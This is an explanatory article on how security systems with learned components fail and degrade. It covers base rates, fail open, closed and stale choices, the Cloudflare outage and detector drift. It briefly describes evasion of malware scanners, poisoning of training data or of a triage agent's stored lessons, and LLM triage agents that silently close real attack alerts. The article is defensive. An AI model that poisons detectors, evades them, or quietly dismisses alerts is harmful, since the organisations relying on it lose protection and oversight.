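# Graceful degradation and contingency planning for security systems with AI components

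## Where learned components sit in security systems and how they fail

Security systems sort events. For example, a mail filter separates attacks from ordinary mail, and a malware detector determines which files may run. Much of this sorting now depends on learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. They range from small classifiers to large language models. Learned components make mistakes, attackers manipulate them, and sometimes they stop responding. Graceful degradation means that when a part fails, the system moves to a lower level of service that its designers defined in advance, instead of stopping or failing unpredictably. Contingency planning is the organisational counterpart, in which people decide in advance who will act, what will temporarily replace the failed part, and how soon normal service must return.

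Most organisations with a security team now have learned components to plan for. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey by a security training institute, found that 78% of practitioners' organisations actively used AI for security, up from 50% a year earlier. *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (World Economic Forum, 2026) gave almost the same figure, 77%. Fewer organisations depend on AI heavily. Among the AI users in the SANS survey, a third described their deployment as useful but not essential, and only 11% said that a failure would have a massive effect on their security.

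### From event to action

Most of these systems process events in the same sequence. An event arrives, such as a message, a file or a login. Software extracts its features, the measurable properties that the detector uses. The detector, which scores or labels events as malicious or harmless, computes a score from these features, and a threshold converts the score into a verdict. People write a policy that assigns an action to each verdict. The system carries out that action automatically, and a person reviews the result for some events.

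Microsoft's hosted mail filter follows the chain almost stage by stage. According to Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*, the filter gives each inbound message a spam score and maps it to a confidence level. Messages at level 0 or 1 go to the inbox. Level 5 or 6 means spam, which the default policy moves to the junk folder and the strict policy quarantines. The detector's output is the same under both policies, so an administrator who distrusts the detector can choose the milder action without changing the model.

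A malware detector on an endpoint (a laptop, server or other device) has less time. Its features may be static, such as byte counts, text strings and header fields, which software can read without running the file. Or they may be behavioural, which requires running the file in an isolated sandbox and logging the processes it starts and the files it deletes. Microsoft says that small models in Microsoft Defender Antivirus reach a verdict on the device within milliseconds. When the device meets something unknown, it sends metadata or the file itself to a cloud service and can block the file while it waits, for 10 seconds by default and 60 at most. If no verdict arrives in that time, Defender lets the file run, which engineers call failing open.

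The newest example is the language model used as an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch for attacks and respond to them. Detectors in a SOC produce far more alerts than people can investigate, so somebody has to triage them by closing or escalating each one. Microsoft sells an agent that runs automatically when a supported alert appears. It closes alerts it classifies as false alarms, leaves incidents it classifies as real open for a human analyst, and writes an explanation for each decision.

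The stages of the chain are harder to separate here. The agent in effect picks its own features by choosing which records to look at, and it returns a reasoned verdict instead of a classifier's number, which an administrator could compare with a threshold. Human review is also uneven. Analysts can inspect and overrule the agent's decisions to close alerts, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review.

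### Errors and base rates

A detector can flag a harmless event as malicious (a false positive) or pass a malicious event as harmless (a false negative). Recall is the share of malicious events it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. The base rate is the share of events reaching the detector that are malicious. It depends on the traffic, not the detector, but it largely determines how useful an alarm is.

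A hypothetical company's mail filter receives 200,000 messages a day, of which 1% (2,000) are malicious and 198,000 are legitimate. The learned filter replaced a set of hand-written rules, which the company keeps as a fallback. A fallback is whatever takes over when people switch off or distrust the learned component.

| Per day | Learned filter | Older rule set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98% | 80% |
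| Attacks caught | 1,960 | 1,600 |
| Attacks let through | 40 | 400 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Good messages held | 198 | 990 |
| All messages held | 2,158 | 2,590 |
| Share of held messages that are attacks | 91% | 62% |

Ten analysts can together review 3,000 messages a day. That is enough to check every message either filter holds, with 842 reviews to spare under the learned filter and 410 under the rule-based filter. Because 3,000 messages are only 1.5% of the day's mail, the analysts cannot replace a filter.

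The last row of the table gives the filter's precision, which equals $br / (br + (1-b)f)$ for base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Suppose there are fewer attacks one day and the base rate falls to 0.1%. The learned filter catches 196 of 200 attacks and still holds about 200 good messages, so only about half of what it holds is malicious, even though its recall and false-positive rate have not changed.

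When the base rate of attacks is low, a detector can get excellent test results and still be useless in practice. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on behaviour logs from 500 malicious and 500 benign programs. The model caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. The researchers considered that false-positive rate too high for practical use, because nearly all files in real traffic are benign. A mail filter with the same two rates would hold 17,424 good messages a day at the invented company, along with 1,924 attacks, and would give the analysts more than six times the work they can do.

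Recall also falls from one stage to the next. If a detector with 98% recall passes its alerts to a triage stage that recognises 60% of the real ones, the two together catch about 59% of attacks. A plan based only on the detector's figures will overestimate how many attacks the system catches.

### Four ways to fail

The first kind of failure occurs when conditions change but the component does not, or when it meets a case it never learned to handle, without any tampering or malfunction. Drift is change over time in the data a detector meets, or in what counts as malicious, relative to its training data. Saul and colleagues measured its effect on a conventional detector that used static features. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year of training. Detectors can also misclassify legitimate mail. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying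 bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that in April 2025 a Microsoft model marked genuine messages from Adobe as spam for two days because they resembled spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that a model in the same service began treating mail from Gmail accounts as spam the day after that problem ended, and that Microsoft did not announce the fix until early May. Neither article states whether the incoming mail or the model had changed. An outsider usually cannot tell, and the operator may need some time to find out.

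In gaming, or evasion, an attacker shapes an input so that an intact detector misjudges it. Malware authors can encrypt or repackage a program to change its static features without changing its behaviour. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research showing that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

In a third group of cases, someone has altered the component itself. The best-known method is poisoning, which corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, but an attacker can also alter a model file, a rule set or a stored instruction. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, might be open to this kind of tampering. Analysts can teach it lessons about email alerts, which it stores and applies to similar alerts later, so a false lesson would distort later verdicts. Microsoft's design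 requires an authorised person to apply each lesson explicitly, runs basic checks for relevance and for conflict with earlier lessons, and keeps a record.

Finally, the component may be unavailable. On 24 January 2026, a temporary error in one part of Gmail's mail processing set off automatic retries, which overloaded the spam-checking systems for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that users meanwhile received mail up to ten minutes late, with a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned it. An outage can also have a more routine cause. Microsoft warns that its triage agent stops working if the login of the account it runs under expires.

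Planners need to distinguish these cases because the remedy for one can worsen another. Retraining on recent data is a sensible response to drift, but if an attacker has poisoned that data, the retrained model will learn from it. Restoring the last known good version (the most recent one that people believe to be sound) undoes tampering but does not correct drift, since an older model is further out of date. Extra server capacity, which helped to end the Gmail outage, does not help when a detector runs quickly but gives wrong results.

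### Why learned components fail silently

Ordinary software often stops visibly when it cannot do its job. A program returns an error if it looks for a missing file and crashes if it divides by zero. A classifier, however, is a mathematical function that produces a score for any input in the right format, so an input unlike anything in its training data raises no error. Similarly, a language model will write a fluent verdict even when it has little evidence. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn of "confident yet incorrect answers" in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that faults in AI systems tend to be harder to identify and diagnose than those in other computer systems.

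The difference is one of degree. Hand-written rules also misjudge events without crashing, and monitoring alerted engineers to the Gmail outage ten minutes after it began. But a person can read a rule and test it in isolation. In an example from Saul and colleagues, Gemini had labelled a harmless program as malware partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When they had the model write that suspicion as an explicit rule and ran the rule on 7,006 benign programs, it flagged 158 of them, which showed that the behaviour was a poor sign of malware.

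Tsegai and colleagues provide the clearest example of silent failure in a language-model analyst. They replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a staged attack, through a live log-search system and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to search for the surrounding evidence. The researchers compared five common agent designs, and each closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

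Empty searches accounted for a good part of this. One design, which alternates between searching and reasoning, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search may find nothing because the agent looked in the wrong place, but the agents tended to treat an empty result as a reason to close the case. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that had retrieved no records. The habit is hard to notice from outside because it usually gives the right answer. In the same situation, the agents correctly closed 937 harmless alerts.

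The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which is far behind the systems of late 2026, so the 40% figure should not be taken as the error rate of current products. How the system was organised also mattered a great deal. Tsegai and colleagues built a version in which a second agent challenges each proposed verdict and a third demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. With the same underlying model, missed attacks fell to 3.1%, but this version sent 18.4% of alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

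*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its benchmark gave agents the relevant network recording with each alert. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96%. The models are newer, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that finding the evidence is harder than judging it. However, half of the alerts in that dataset were real attacks, and Claude misjudged 4 of the 50 false alarms. If it misjudged false alarms at the same rate in a SOC where 1% of alerts are real, only about one in nine of its escalations would be an attack.

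Security teams are more likely to hear about false positives than missed attacks. A customer whose invoice is quarantined complains, but a successful phishing message goes unnoticed until someone discovers the theft. Organisations could compensate by measuring both kinds of error, but few do. In Bromiley's survey, 45% tracked the time and money that AI saved them, 25% tracked recall and 17% tracked the false-positive rate. Yet 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response, and about two-thirds said that AI guidance had led them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. A team that tracks only its workload could mistake a halving of its detector's recall for an improvement, because fewer alerts would arrive.

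### Incident response and contingency planning

Incident response is the organised handling of a security failure. Its stages are preparation, detection, containment, recovery and learning. At the invented company, preparation includes keeping the old rule set in working order. Detection means noticing that the learned filter has begun to pass attacks. Staff then contain the problem before they fully understand it, for instance by switching to the rules and removing suspicious messages from inboxes. To recover, they return a sound filter to service. Afterwards, they change the system or the plan so that the same failure is less likely or less harmful. The current US guide, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses slightly different labels and treats preparation as part of everyday risk management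 rather than as a stage of each incident.

Contingency planning sets out how an organisation will keep a function going while the usual means are unavailable. The recovery time objective is the target for how quickly the function must return. The recovery point objective is the point in time to which data must be restorable, which limits how much recent data can be lost. For a learned filter, that data includes the model version and the analysts' latest corrections. An alternate process does the work in the meantime; NIST lists moving to another site, using other equipment and returning to manual methods. The invented company's alternate process is its rule set. Based on the table above, if mail arrives evenly through the day, each hour on the rules lets through 15 more attacks and holds 33 more good messages than the learned filter would. An hour with no filter lets through 83 attacks.

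Recovery objectives were developed for disruptions with an obvious start, such as fires, floods and server failures. When a failure is silent, damage accumulates long before anyone notices and starts timing the recovery. A poisoned model's recovery point must be earlier than the corruption, and finding out when the corruption began may take longer than restoring the file.

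## Graceful degradation and the choice between failing open, closed and stale

The invented company's old rule set is a worse filter than its learned one, but someone decided in advance that it would be acceptable for a while. Graceful degradation depends on such decisions. A system degrades gracefully if its designers have written down an ordered set of acceptable service levels and the conditions for moving between them, and the system then behaves as they specified. Partial service that survives a fault by chance does not qualify, even if it is useful.

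Computer scientists have been writing lower service levels into specifications for decades. Herlihy and Wing (1991) proposed a lattice of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints that the program can still meet. The program follows the strictest specification while it can and drops constraints as failures occur. For example, a mail service might be required to scan every message and to deliver within a minute. Dropping the first constraint gives prompt but unscanned mail, and dropping the second gives scanned but late mail. Neither is plainly worse than the other, so someone has to choose.

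Knight and Sullivan (2000), in *On the Definition of Survivability*, argued that reliability and availability were inadequate goals for systems such as banking networks, because neither treats degraded service as an explicit requirement. They wanted designers to specify which degraded services are acceptable, in what circumstances each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time. They called a system survivable if it meets such a specification. *The Willow Architecture* (Knight, Heimbigner and colleagues, 2001) distinguished survivability from graceful degradation, because a survivable system may offer a different service in an emergency, not just a reduced one, and its requirements state each alternative precisely. Other engineers use "graceful degradation" more loosely. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) uses it to mean stopping a car's less important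 applications so that the more important ones keep running. The stricter approach suits security better, because a service level has to be written down before anyone can test whether it holds up against an attacker.

For the invented company's mail, the written levels might look like this:

| Level | What handles the mail | When the company moves here | Longest stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current learned filter | Normal service | No limit |
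| 2 | Last known good version of the filter | The current version fails to load or misbehaves | One week |
| 3 | Old rule set | No version of the filter is usable | Two days |
| 4 | No filter: mail from known correspondents arrives with a warning, and the rest waits | The rules fail too | Four hours |

Level 4 is an example of a different service, because normal mail carries no warning. When a time limit expires, a manager has to extend it or choose something else, so an emergency arrangement is less likely to become permanent through neglect.

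In *Assured Reconfiguration*, Knight and Strunk (2005) applied the idea to a drone. Each application on board has a list of specifications ranging from desired to crucial functionality. The states of the power supply, the rudder and the autopilot serve as triggers (measured conditions, fixed in advance, that start a planned response) and determine which specifications apply. If the autopilot partly fails, the drone drops from full service to holding its altitude. On battery power, the autopilot turns off and only basic flight control remains. Each move between levels has to finish within a time limit, maintain certain safety properties throughout, and end in a configuration that suits the circumstances. Knight and Strunk wrote the example in a formal language, which generated 75 conditions to check, and showed that the required properties held.

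Their scheme assumes fail-stop components, which halt when they cannot do their job instead of producing wrong output. Learned components fit this assumption badly because they often fail silently. The drone's software can detect that it is running on battery, but a drifting detector sends no signal to trigger the move to a lower level. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, noted that faults can also lower the quality of a service that still meets its specification. If the specification for a malware detector requires only an answer within a second, the detector can lose half its recall and still comply. The written levels therefore need to include recall and false positives, even though these are much harder to measure than response time.

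The most detailed recent evidence on how many levels of degradation to have comes from *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft's Bing search engine copes with overload. Each service inside Bing used to protect itself by its own rules, such as switching off features or dropping low-priority requests. In one incident, a load spike of under ten minutes pushed a shared model service past its capacity. The service cut back as planned and stayed up, but other services kept calling it at the old rate. The share of repeated queries that got identical answers fell from about 90% to about 63% and took over four hours to recover.

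Bing's engineers have since defined six states for the whole product, ordered by severity and tested in advance. Each state specifies what every service does. The new system handles about two surges a week and keeps the loss on Bing's relevance score below 0.5 points, even at more than twice the usual peak load. In the earlier incident, the score fell by 1.11 points. The comparison is uncontrolled, since it sets one incident against many routine surges, but it shows how a product can degrade badly even when each of its parts degrades sensibly.

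*AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) points out that degradation can be gradual and that users tolerate different amounts of it in different settings, and recommends treating degraded service as a continuum rather than a set of fixed levels. This describes a drifting detector fairly well, but a continuum is hard to rehearse. A team with six fixed states has six things to test, while ten independent on-off switches produce 1,024 combinations. Risvik and colleagues deliberately gave up some fine control for this reason. A security team has even more reason to do so, because it must also consider what an attacker could do in each state.

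### Redundancy, robustness and resilience

Al-Kuwaiti et al. (2009) note in *A Comparative Analysis of Network Dependability, Fault-Tolerance, Reliability, Security, and Survivability* that several terms overlap with graceful degradation, partly because they developed in different fields. One is redundancy, which means keeping spare parts that do the same job so that full service continues when one breaks. Redundancy works well against hardware faults, which tend to affect one machine at a time, but it does little when a learned component is wrong, because a second copy of the model gives the same message the same wrong score.

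Robustness means that a component keeps working correctly when its inputs or surroundings are abnormal. The invented company could make its filter more robust by training it to cope with deliberate misspellings, and could add redundancy by buying a second server for it. The old rules are a fallback for when these measures are not enough.

Resilience is the broadest of these terms. ResiliNets, a wiki on network resilience, defines it as the ability to provide and maintain an acceptable level of service in the face of faults and challenges to normal operation. An organisation can pursue resilience through any of the measures above and through quick repair. A system can degrade gracefully without being very resilient, for instance if it drops to a safe lower level of service and nobody can restore full service.

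### Three defaults

When a system cannot complete a check, it can fail open and let the event through, fail closed and block it, or fail stale and keep running on the last version or data known to work. Failing stale is possible only if the fault lies in something recent, such as an update, and an older copy is available, so it does not help when the servers are down.

Traditional security engineering favours failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. They argued that the designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and that refusal is the safer outcome in those cases. They also argued that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to produce a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in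 normal use.

This principle is hard to apply to detectors. A mail filter or malware scanner looks for reasons to refuse and passes everything else, so its mistakes tend to go unnoticed. The company can't easily reverse this default, because a mail system that accepted only approved senders would satisfy the principle but block mail from new customers. The principle gives good guidance on who may log in to a system, but when a detector stops working, the company still has to weigh the harms of each option.

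### Pricing the choice

Let $p$ be the share of events that are malicious, $M$ the cost of a miss and $B$ the cost of a wrongful block. Without a working detector, letting an event through costs $pM$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. Failing open is cheaper when

$$pM < (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{M}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

That means a miss has to do less than 99 times as much harm as a block when $p$ = 1%, and less than 9 times as much when $p$ = 10%.

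This is a simple case of a more general idea. *Information Survivability Control Systems* (Sullivan, Knight and colleagues, 1999) envisages control software that chooses a configuration at each moment to minimise cost under current conditions, while keeping that cost within acceptable limits. The limits matter because the inequality uses only averages, and a low average cost does not protect a company that one missed attack could bankrupt.

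A fallback is a third option. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, it costs $p(1-r)M + (1-p)fB$ per event. At the invented company, the old rules are a mediocre filter (80% recall, 0.5% false positives), but they cost less than either failing open or failing closed when a miss costs between about 0.6 and 490 times as much as a block. Below that range, failing open costs the least, and above it, failing closed does.

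Suppose the learned filter fails for four hours, during which 33,333 messages arrive, 333 of them malicious. The last three columns give the total harm, in units of one wrongful block, under three assumptions about how much harm a miss does.

| Response | Attacks delivered | Good messages held | Miss = 50 blocks | Miss = 200 blocks | Miss = 1,000 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail open | 333 | 0 | 16,700 | 66,700 | 333,300 |
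| Fail closed | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Old rules | 67 | 165 | 3,500 | 13,500 | 66,800 |
| Fail stale | 7 | 33 | 370 | 1,400 | 6,700 |

The last row assumes that a bad update caused the failure and that the previous version is as accurate as the current one normally is. If both are true, failing stale is the obvious choice. If no older version will run, the company should use the rules, unless it thinks a miss is so harmful that stopping the mail is better.

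The cost of a block also depends on what happens to the held mail. If analysts have to release 33,333 messages by hand, at 3,000 a day, the last one arrives 11 days late. If the filter scans the queue automatically when it comes back, a block only delays the mail. If one message in 100 is malicious and each miss costs $500, delivering an unscanned message costs $5 on average. If each hour of delay to a good message costs $1, holding the mail is cheaper as long as staff expect the filter back within about five hours. Microsoft Defender's ten-second wait before it lets an unknown file run is a similar tradeoff on a much shorter timescale.

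All of these figures use the malicious share on an ordinary day. An attacker who can cause the failure, or who watches for one and acts quickly, can raise that share. If someone learns that the company's filter is failing open and sends 10,000 extra attacks during the four hours, the malicious share rises from 1% to 24%. Failing open is then the better choice only if a miss costs less than about three times as much as a block. The calculation should therefore use the value of $p$ during the outage, which past traffic may predict poorly, especially if attackers can bring the filter down themselves by flooding it or sending a file that crashes it.

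Failing closed gives attackers a different opportunity, because someone who wants to stop the company's mail needs only to disable the filter. Knight, Heimbigner and colleagues designed a system that could disconnect or reconfigure large parts of a network in response to a threat. Since an intruder might try to provoke that response, they included a mechanism to vet the information behind each decision. A planner therefore has to consider whether the likely attackers are fraudsters, who gain when a filter fails open, or saboteurs, who gain when it fails closed. Falling back to the old rules reduces the reward for both, because those rules would still stop about 80% of the surge, provided it resembled ordinary attacks, and let nearly all good mail through.

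### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. In November 2025, a fault in this component made a large part of the network return errors. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

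The model reads a file that lists its features. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare's software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that accounts could see the details of a second, underlying set of tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns without specifying the database, so it began returning duplicates after the change.

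The proxy, the program that relays visitors' requests, had reserved memory for 200 features. That seemed generous, since the model used about 60. The bad file went over the limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, although going from 60 features to more than 200 would be more than a tripling.)

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the size check returned an error that the code did not handle, so the program crashed and visitors got an error page. In effect the new proxy failed closed, though nobody had chosen that. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while customers who did not use it saw no effect.

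The false positives are a subtler failure than the crash. On Cloudflare's scale, low scores indicate bots, and zero means that the system has not computed a score. A rule that blocks every request below some threshold therefore also blocks requests with a score of zero, unless it makes an exception for them. With a separate rule for zero, each customer could have decided in advance how to handle requests without a score.

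The symptoms looked like an attack. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, and the query ran every five minutes. If it ran on a part of the database that had already changed, the network got a bad file; otherwise it got a good one. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, describes how this looked from outside, where the same test of the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers thought this very unusual for an internal error. Then the company's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure, went down by coincidence. In the internal incident chat, staff worried that this was another in a recent series of very large floods of hostile traffic.

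| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the database permissions change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors reach visitors (the post-mortem gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected internal services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is to blame and work on restoring an earlier one |
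| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

An automated test detected the failure within minutes, but people needed two more hours to find the cause. After that, restoring the file took less than an hour.

Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed during the outage. Most people who tried to log in got an error page instead of the application, though those already logged in could continue working. Of all the products in the outage, Email Security came closest to degrading gracefully. It lost a source of data on the reputation of senders' addresses but kept processing and delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

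Some customers failed open manually by routing traffic around Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw the first of them do this at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, and the social network X followed at about 13:40. Their sites became reachable again but without Cloudflare's bot filtering, and some ran without it for 24 hours or longer. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these customers were following a plan. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations to ask themselves afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes, whether there was a plan to undo them, and what the intended fallback would be next time.

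### Stale first, then open or closed

Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished a redesign prompted by this outage and a shorter one in December 2025. Products critical for customer traffic now fail stale where they can, which means they reject new data they cannot read and keep using the old data. Where that is impossible, the product teams have chosen to fail open or closed, depending on whether serving traffic with reduced functionality is better than not serving it. Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare also now releases such files in stages, so a bad one should reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detects it.

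In its plan for the redesign, published in December, Cloudflare identified two places where a better default would probably have protected customers. The code that read the feature file should have fallen back on validated defaults, even though that would have lost some recent fine-tuning. When the bot module failed, the proxy should have let traffic through with a passable classification instead of dropping it. The second remedy is more general because it works whatever goes wrong inside the module, as long as the module visibly fails.

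The cost calculation supports putting stale first, because a feature file that is a few minutes old is nearly as good as a new one. Failing open as the second resort is more debatable. Suppose that 30% of requests to a website come from bots. Failing open is then cheaper if letting a bot in costs less than 2.3 times as much as turning a human visitor away. That is probably true of an online shop whose bots mostly copy prices, but it may well be false of a bank's login page, where bots try out stolen passwords. A single default for all customers will suit one of these sites better than the other, so the customer with more to lose needs its own stricter setting.

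The new procedure also covers only some of the ways an update can go wrong. Cloudflare describes a check for data that its software cannot read. A readable file that causes the model to misjudge requests would pass that check, so the system would not revert to the previous file.

### Hard cases

A hospital might use a learned detector to check logins to its patient-record system for stolen credentials. If the detector stops responding and one login in 10,000 is malicious, failing open does less expected harm than failing closed, unless a missed malicious login is at least 9,999 times as harmful as a blocked legitimate one. Both harms vary so widely that the hospital could argue about their averages for a long time without settling the choice. Most blocked logins waste a nurse's time, but one might delay treatment until it is too late, and while most stolen logins expose some records, one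 might let an attacker shut down every computer in the building.

A hospital does better to set a separate default for each action than a single one for its whole record system. If the detector fails open, staff still need their passwords and badges, and strangers still get no access. Reading one patient's record from a ward computer can fail open, with a log entry for someone to check in the morning. Exporting thousands of records or creating a new administrator can fail closed, because it can nearly always wait. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a similarly mixed rule, a shop's emergency exit that outsiders cannot come in through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

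Limited staff also make it hard to fail closed. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts can read 200. Normally a language-model agent closes most of the alerts and passes on the rest. If the agent goes down, the cautious-looking choice is to fail closed and send everything to the analysts. But 800 alerts will then sit unread in a queue while any attacks behind them proceed. The SOC has failed open for those alerts without deciding to, and arrival order determines which ones they are. The inequality doesn't account for this because it treats each event separately. When the agent is down, the SOC would do better to rank alerts by a simple rule, such as the importance of the affected machine, and accept openly that nobody will read the lowest-ranked ones.

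Failing stale becomes dangerous when the data age quickly. Saul and colleagues measured a conventional malware detector that declined so slowly that running last week's version would make little difference. Phishing attackers may adapt much faster. If the last known good version of the invented company's filter loses two percentage points of recall a day, it falls from 98% to 80% in nine days. By then it catches no more attacks than the old rules, if those have not aged too. At that rate, the one-week limit on level 2 leaves the company a margin of two days.

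For some data, even a day-old copy is too old. Suppose the doors in an office check badges against a central list and use yesterday's copy when the connection fails. Failing stale then lets in someone dismissed this morning, as failing open would, and locks out someone hired this morning, as failing closed would. The obvious remedy is to give each copy an expiry time and decide what happens after that, which might be posting a guard at the front entrance and keeping the server room locked.

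An attacker may also prefer a stale detector to a broken one. Anyone who can block updates can keep the detector on a version they have had time to study, and revise an attack until that version fails to detect it. The detector still responds promptly and raises no errors, so its operators will notice only if the software reports the age of its model and data, and if they have set an age at which somebody has to act.

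## Detectors that go wrong as the world changes

A detector's model stays the same after release, while the mail, programs and logins it scores keep changing. The detector can therefore get worse even without a failed update, a tampered file or an overloaded server. This drift takes several forms, which need different repairs.

### What changes

Let $X$ be the features of an event and $Y$ the truth about it, with $Y=1$ for malicious and $Y=0$ for harmless. A detector learns from examples of the two together, whose joint distribution factors in two ways:

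$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

In a change in inputs, or covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, if the invented company opens an office in Brazil, it will start to receive mail in Portuguese. A message with given features is as likely to be an attack as before, but the filter was trained on few Portuguese messages, so its scores for them may be little better than guesses. Training it on more Portuguese mail would fix this.

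A change in base rates alters $P(Y)$ but not $P(X \mid Y)$, as when ordinary phishing surges before a tax deadline. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision changes, and so does the right verdict on a borderline message. Suppose a combination of features is 99 times as common in attacks as in good mail. When 1% of mail is malicious, half of the messages with those features are attacks. That share falls to 9% when 0.1% of mail is malicious and rises to 92% when 10% is. The company should respond by moving the threshold, which doesn't require retraining.

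A change in what counts as malicious alters $P(Y \mid X)$, so the correct verdict for the same features changes. A remote-support program might be harmless on office computers for years, until a gang starts installing it to control victims' machines. The file is identical, and training on more of last year's data would only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong verdict. Some researchers reserve the term "concept drift" for this case. For example, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) defines it as a change in the relation between the input and the target.

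Antivirus verdicts on the same app can change too. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, rechecked Android apps that antivirus products had once flagged. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 originally labelled malicious, 1,108 (5.2%) now count as benign, though the share was below 1% for most other years. Some of these revisions probably correct old mistakes and others reflect a new standard.

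Real malware mixes these changes. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) distinguishes new versions of known malware families (groups of related malicious programs) from new families. If a new family looks like ordinary software, $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed in a region the detector classified as safe. If it looks like nothing in the training data, the main change is in $P(X)$, but the operator sees only a missed attack in both cases.

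### Old data and mismatched pipelines

Two other faults look like drift even if nothing has changed since the detector's release.

A detector trained this month on six-year-old files is out of date from its first day. Academic researchers faced this problem. When *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) came out, the newest public dataset of comparable size with both malicious and harmless programs was about six years old. A model's release date does not show how old its training data is, so the team should also record the date of the newest labelled example in that data.

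The other is a mismatch between the code that computes features for training and the code that computes them live. Joyce and colleagues report that the code for older EMBER features depends on outdated versions of a file-parsing library, which have become difficult to install. A company that trained with the old library but ran a newer one in production could feed its detector different numbers for the same file.

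The source of the data can cause a similar mismatch. Saul and colleagues describe earlier research on detectors that failed when their behaviour logs came from a different sandbox. In one sandbox's data, "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples, all of them malware. A detector trained on that data could rely on the word, even though its link to malware is a quirk of how the data was collected.

Engineers can check for a mismatch by running an old file through the live pipeline and comparing the result with the file's stored training features. The file has not changed, so any difference comes from the software.

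### How random tests hid the decay

Researchers used to test malware detectors mostly by shuffling a collection of files and holding some back. This lets a detector train on files newer than those it is tested on. If its training set includes a malicious app from December, it can easily recognise a closely related one from the previous March.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much splitting training and test data at random inflated detectors' scores. They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. With random splits, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

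An unrealistic share of malware could hide the decay almost completely. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on random splits and 0.96 in date order, only slightly above the 0.95 that a detector would score by flagging every app. The researchers therefore asked for test data with a realistic share of malware, training data that all predates the test data, and malicious and harmless samples from the same periods.

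They also proposed a measure called area under time. If $f_k$ is a detector's performance in the $k$-th of $N$ test periods, then

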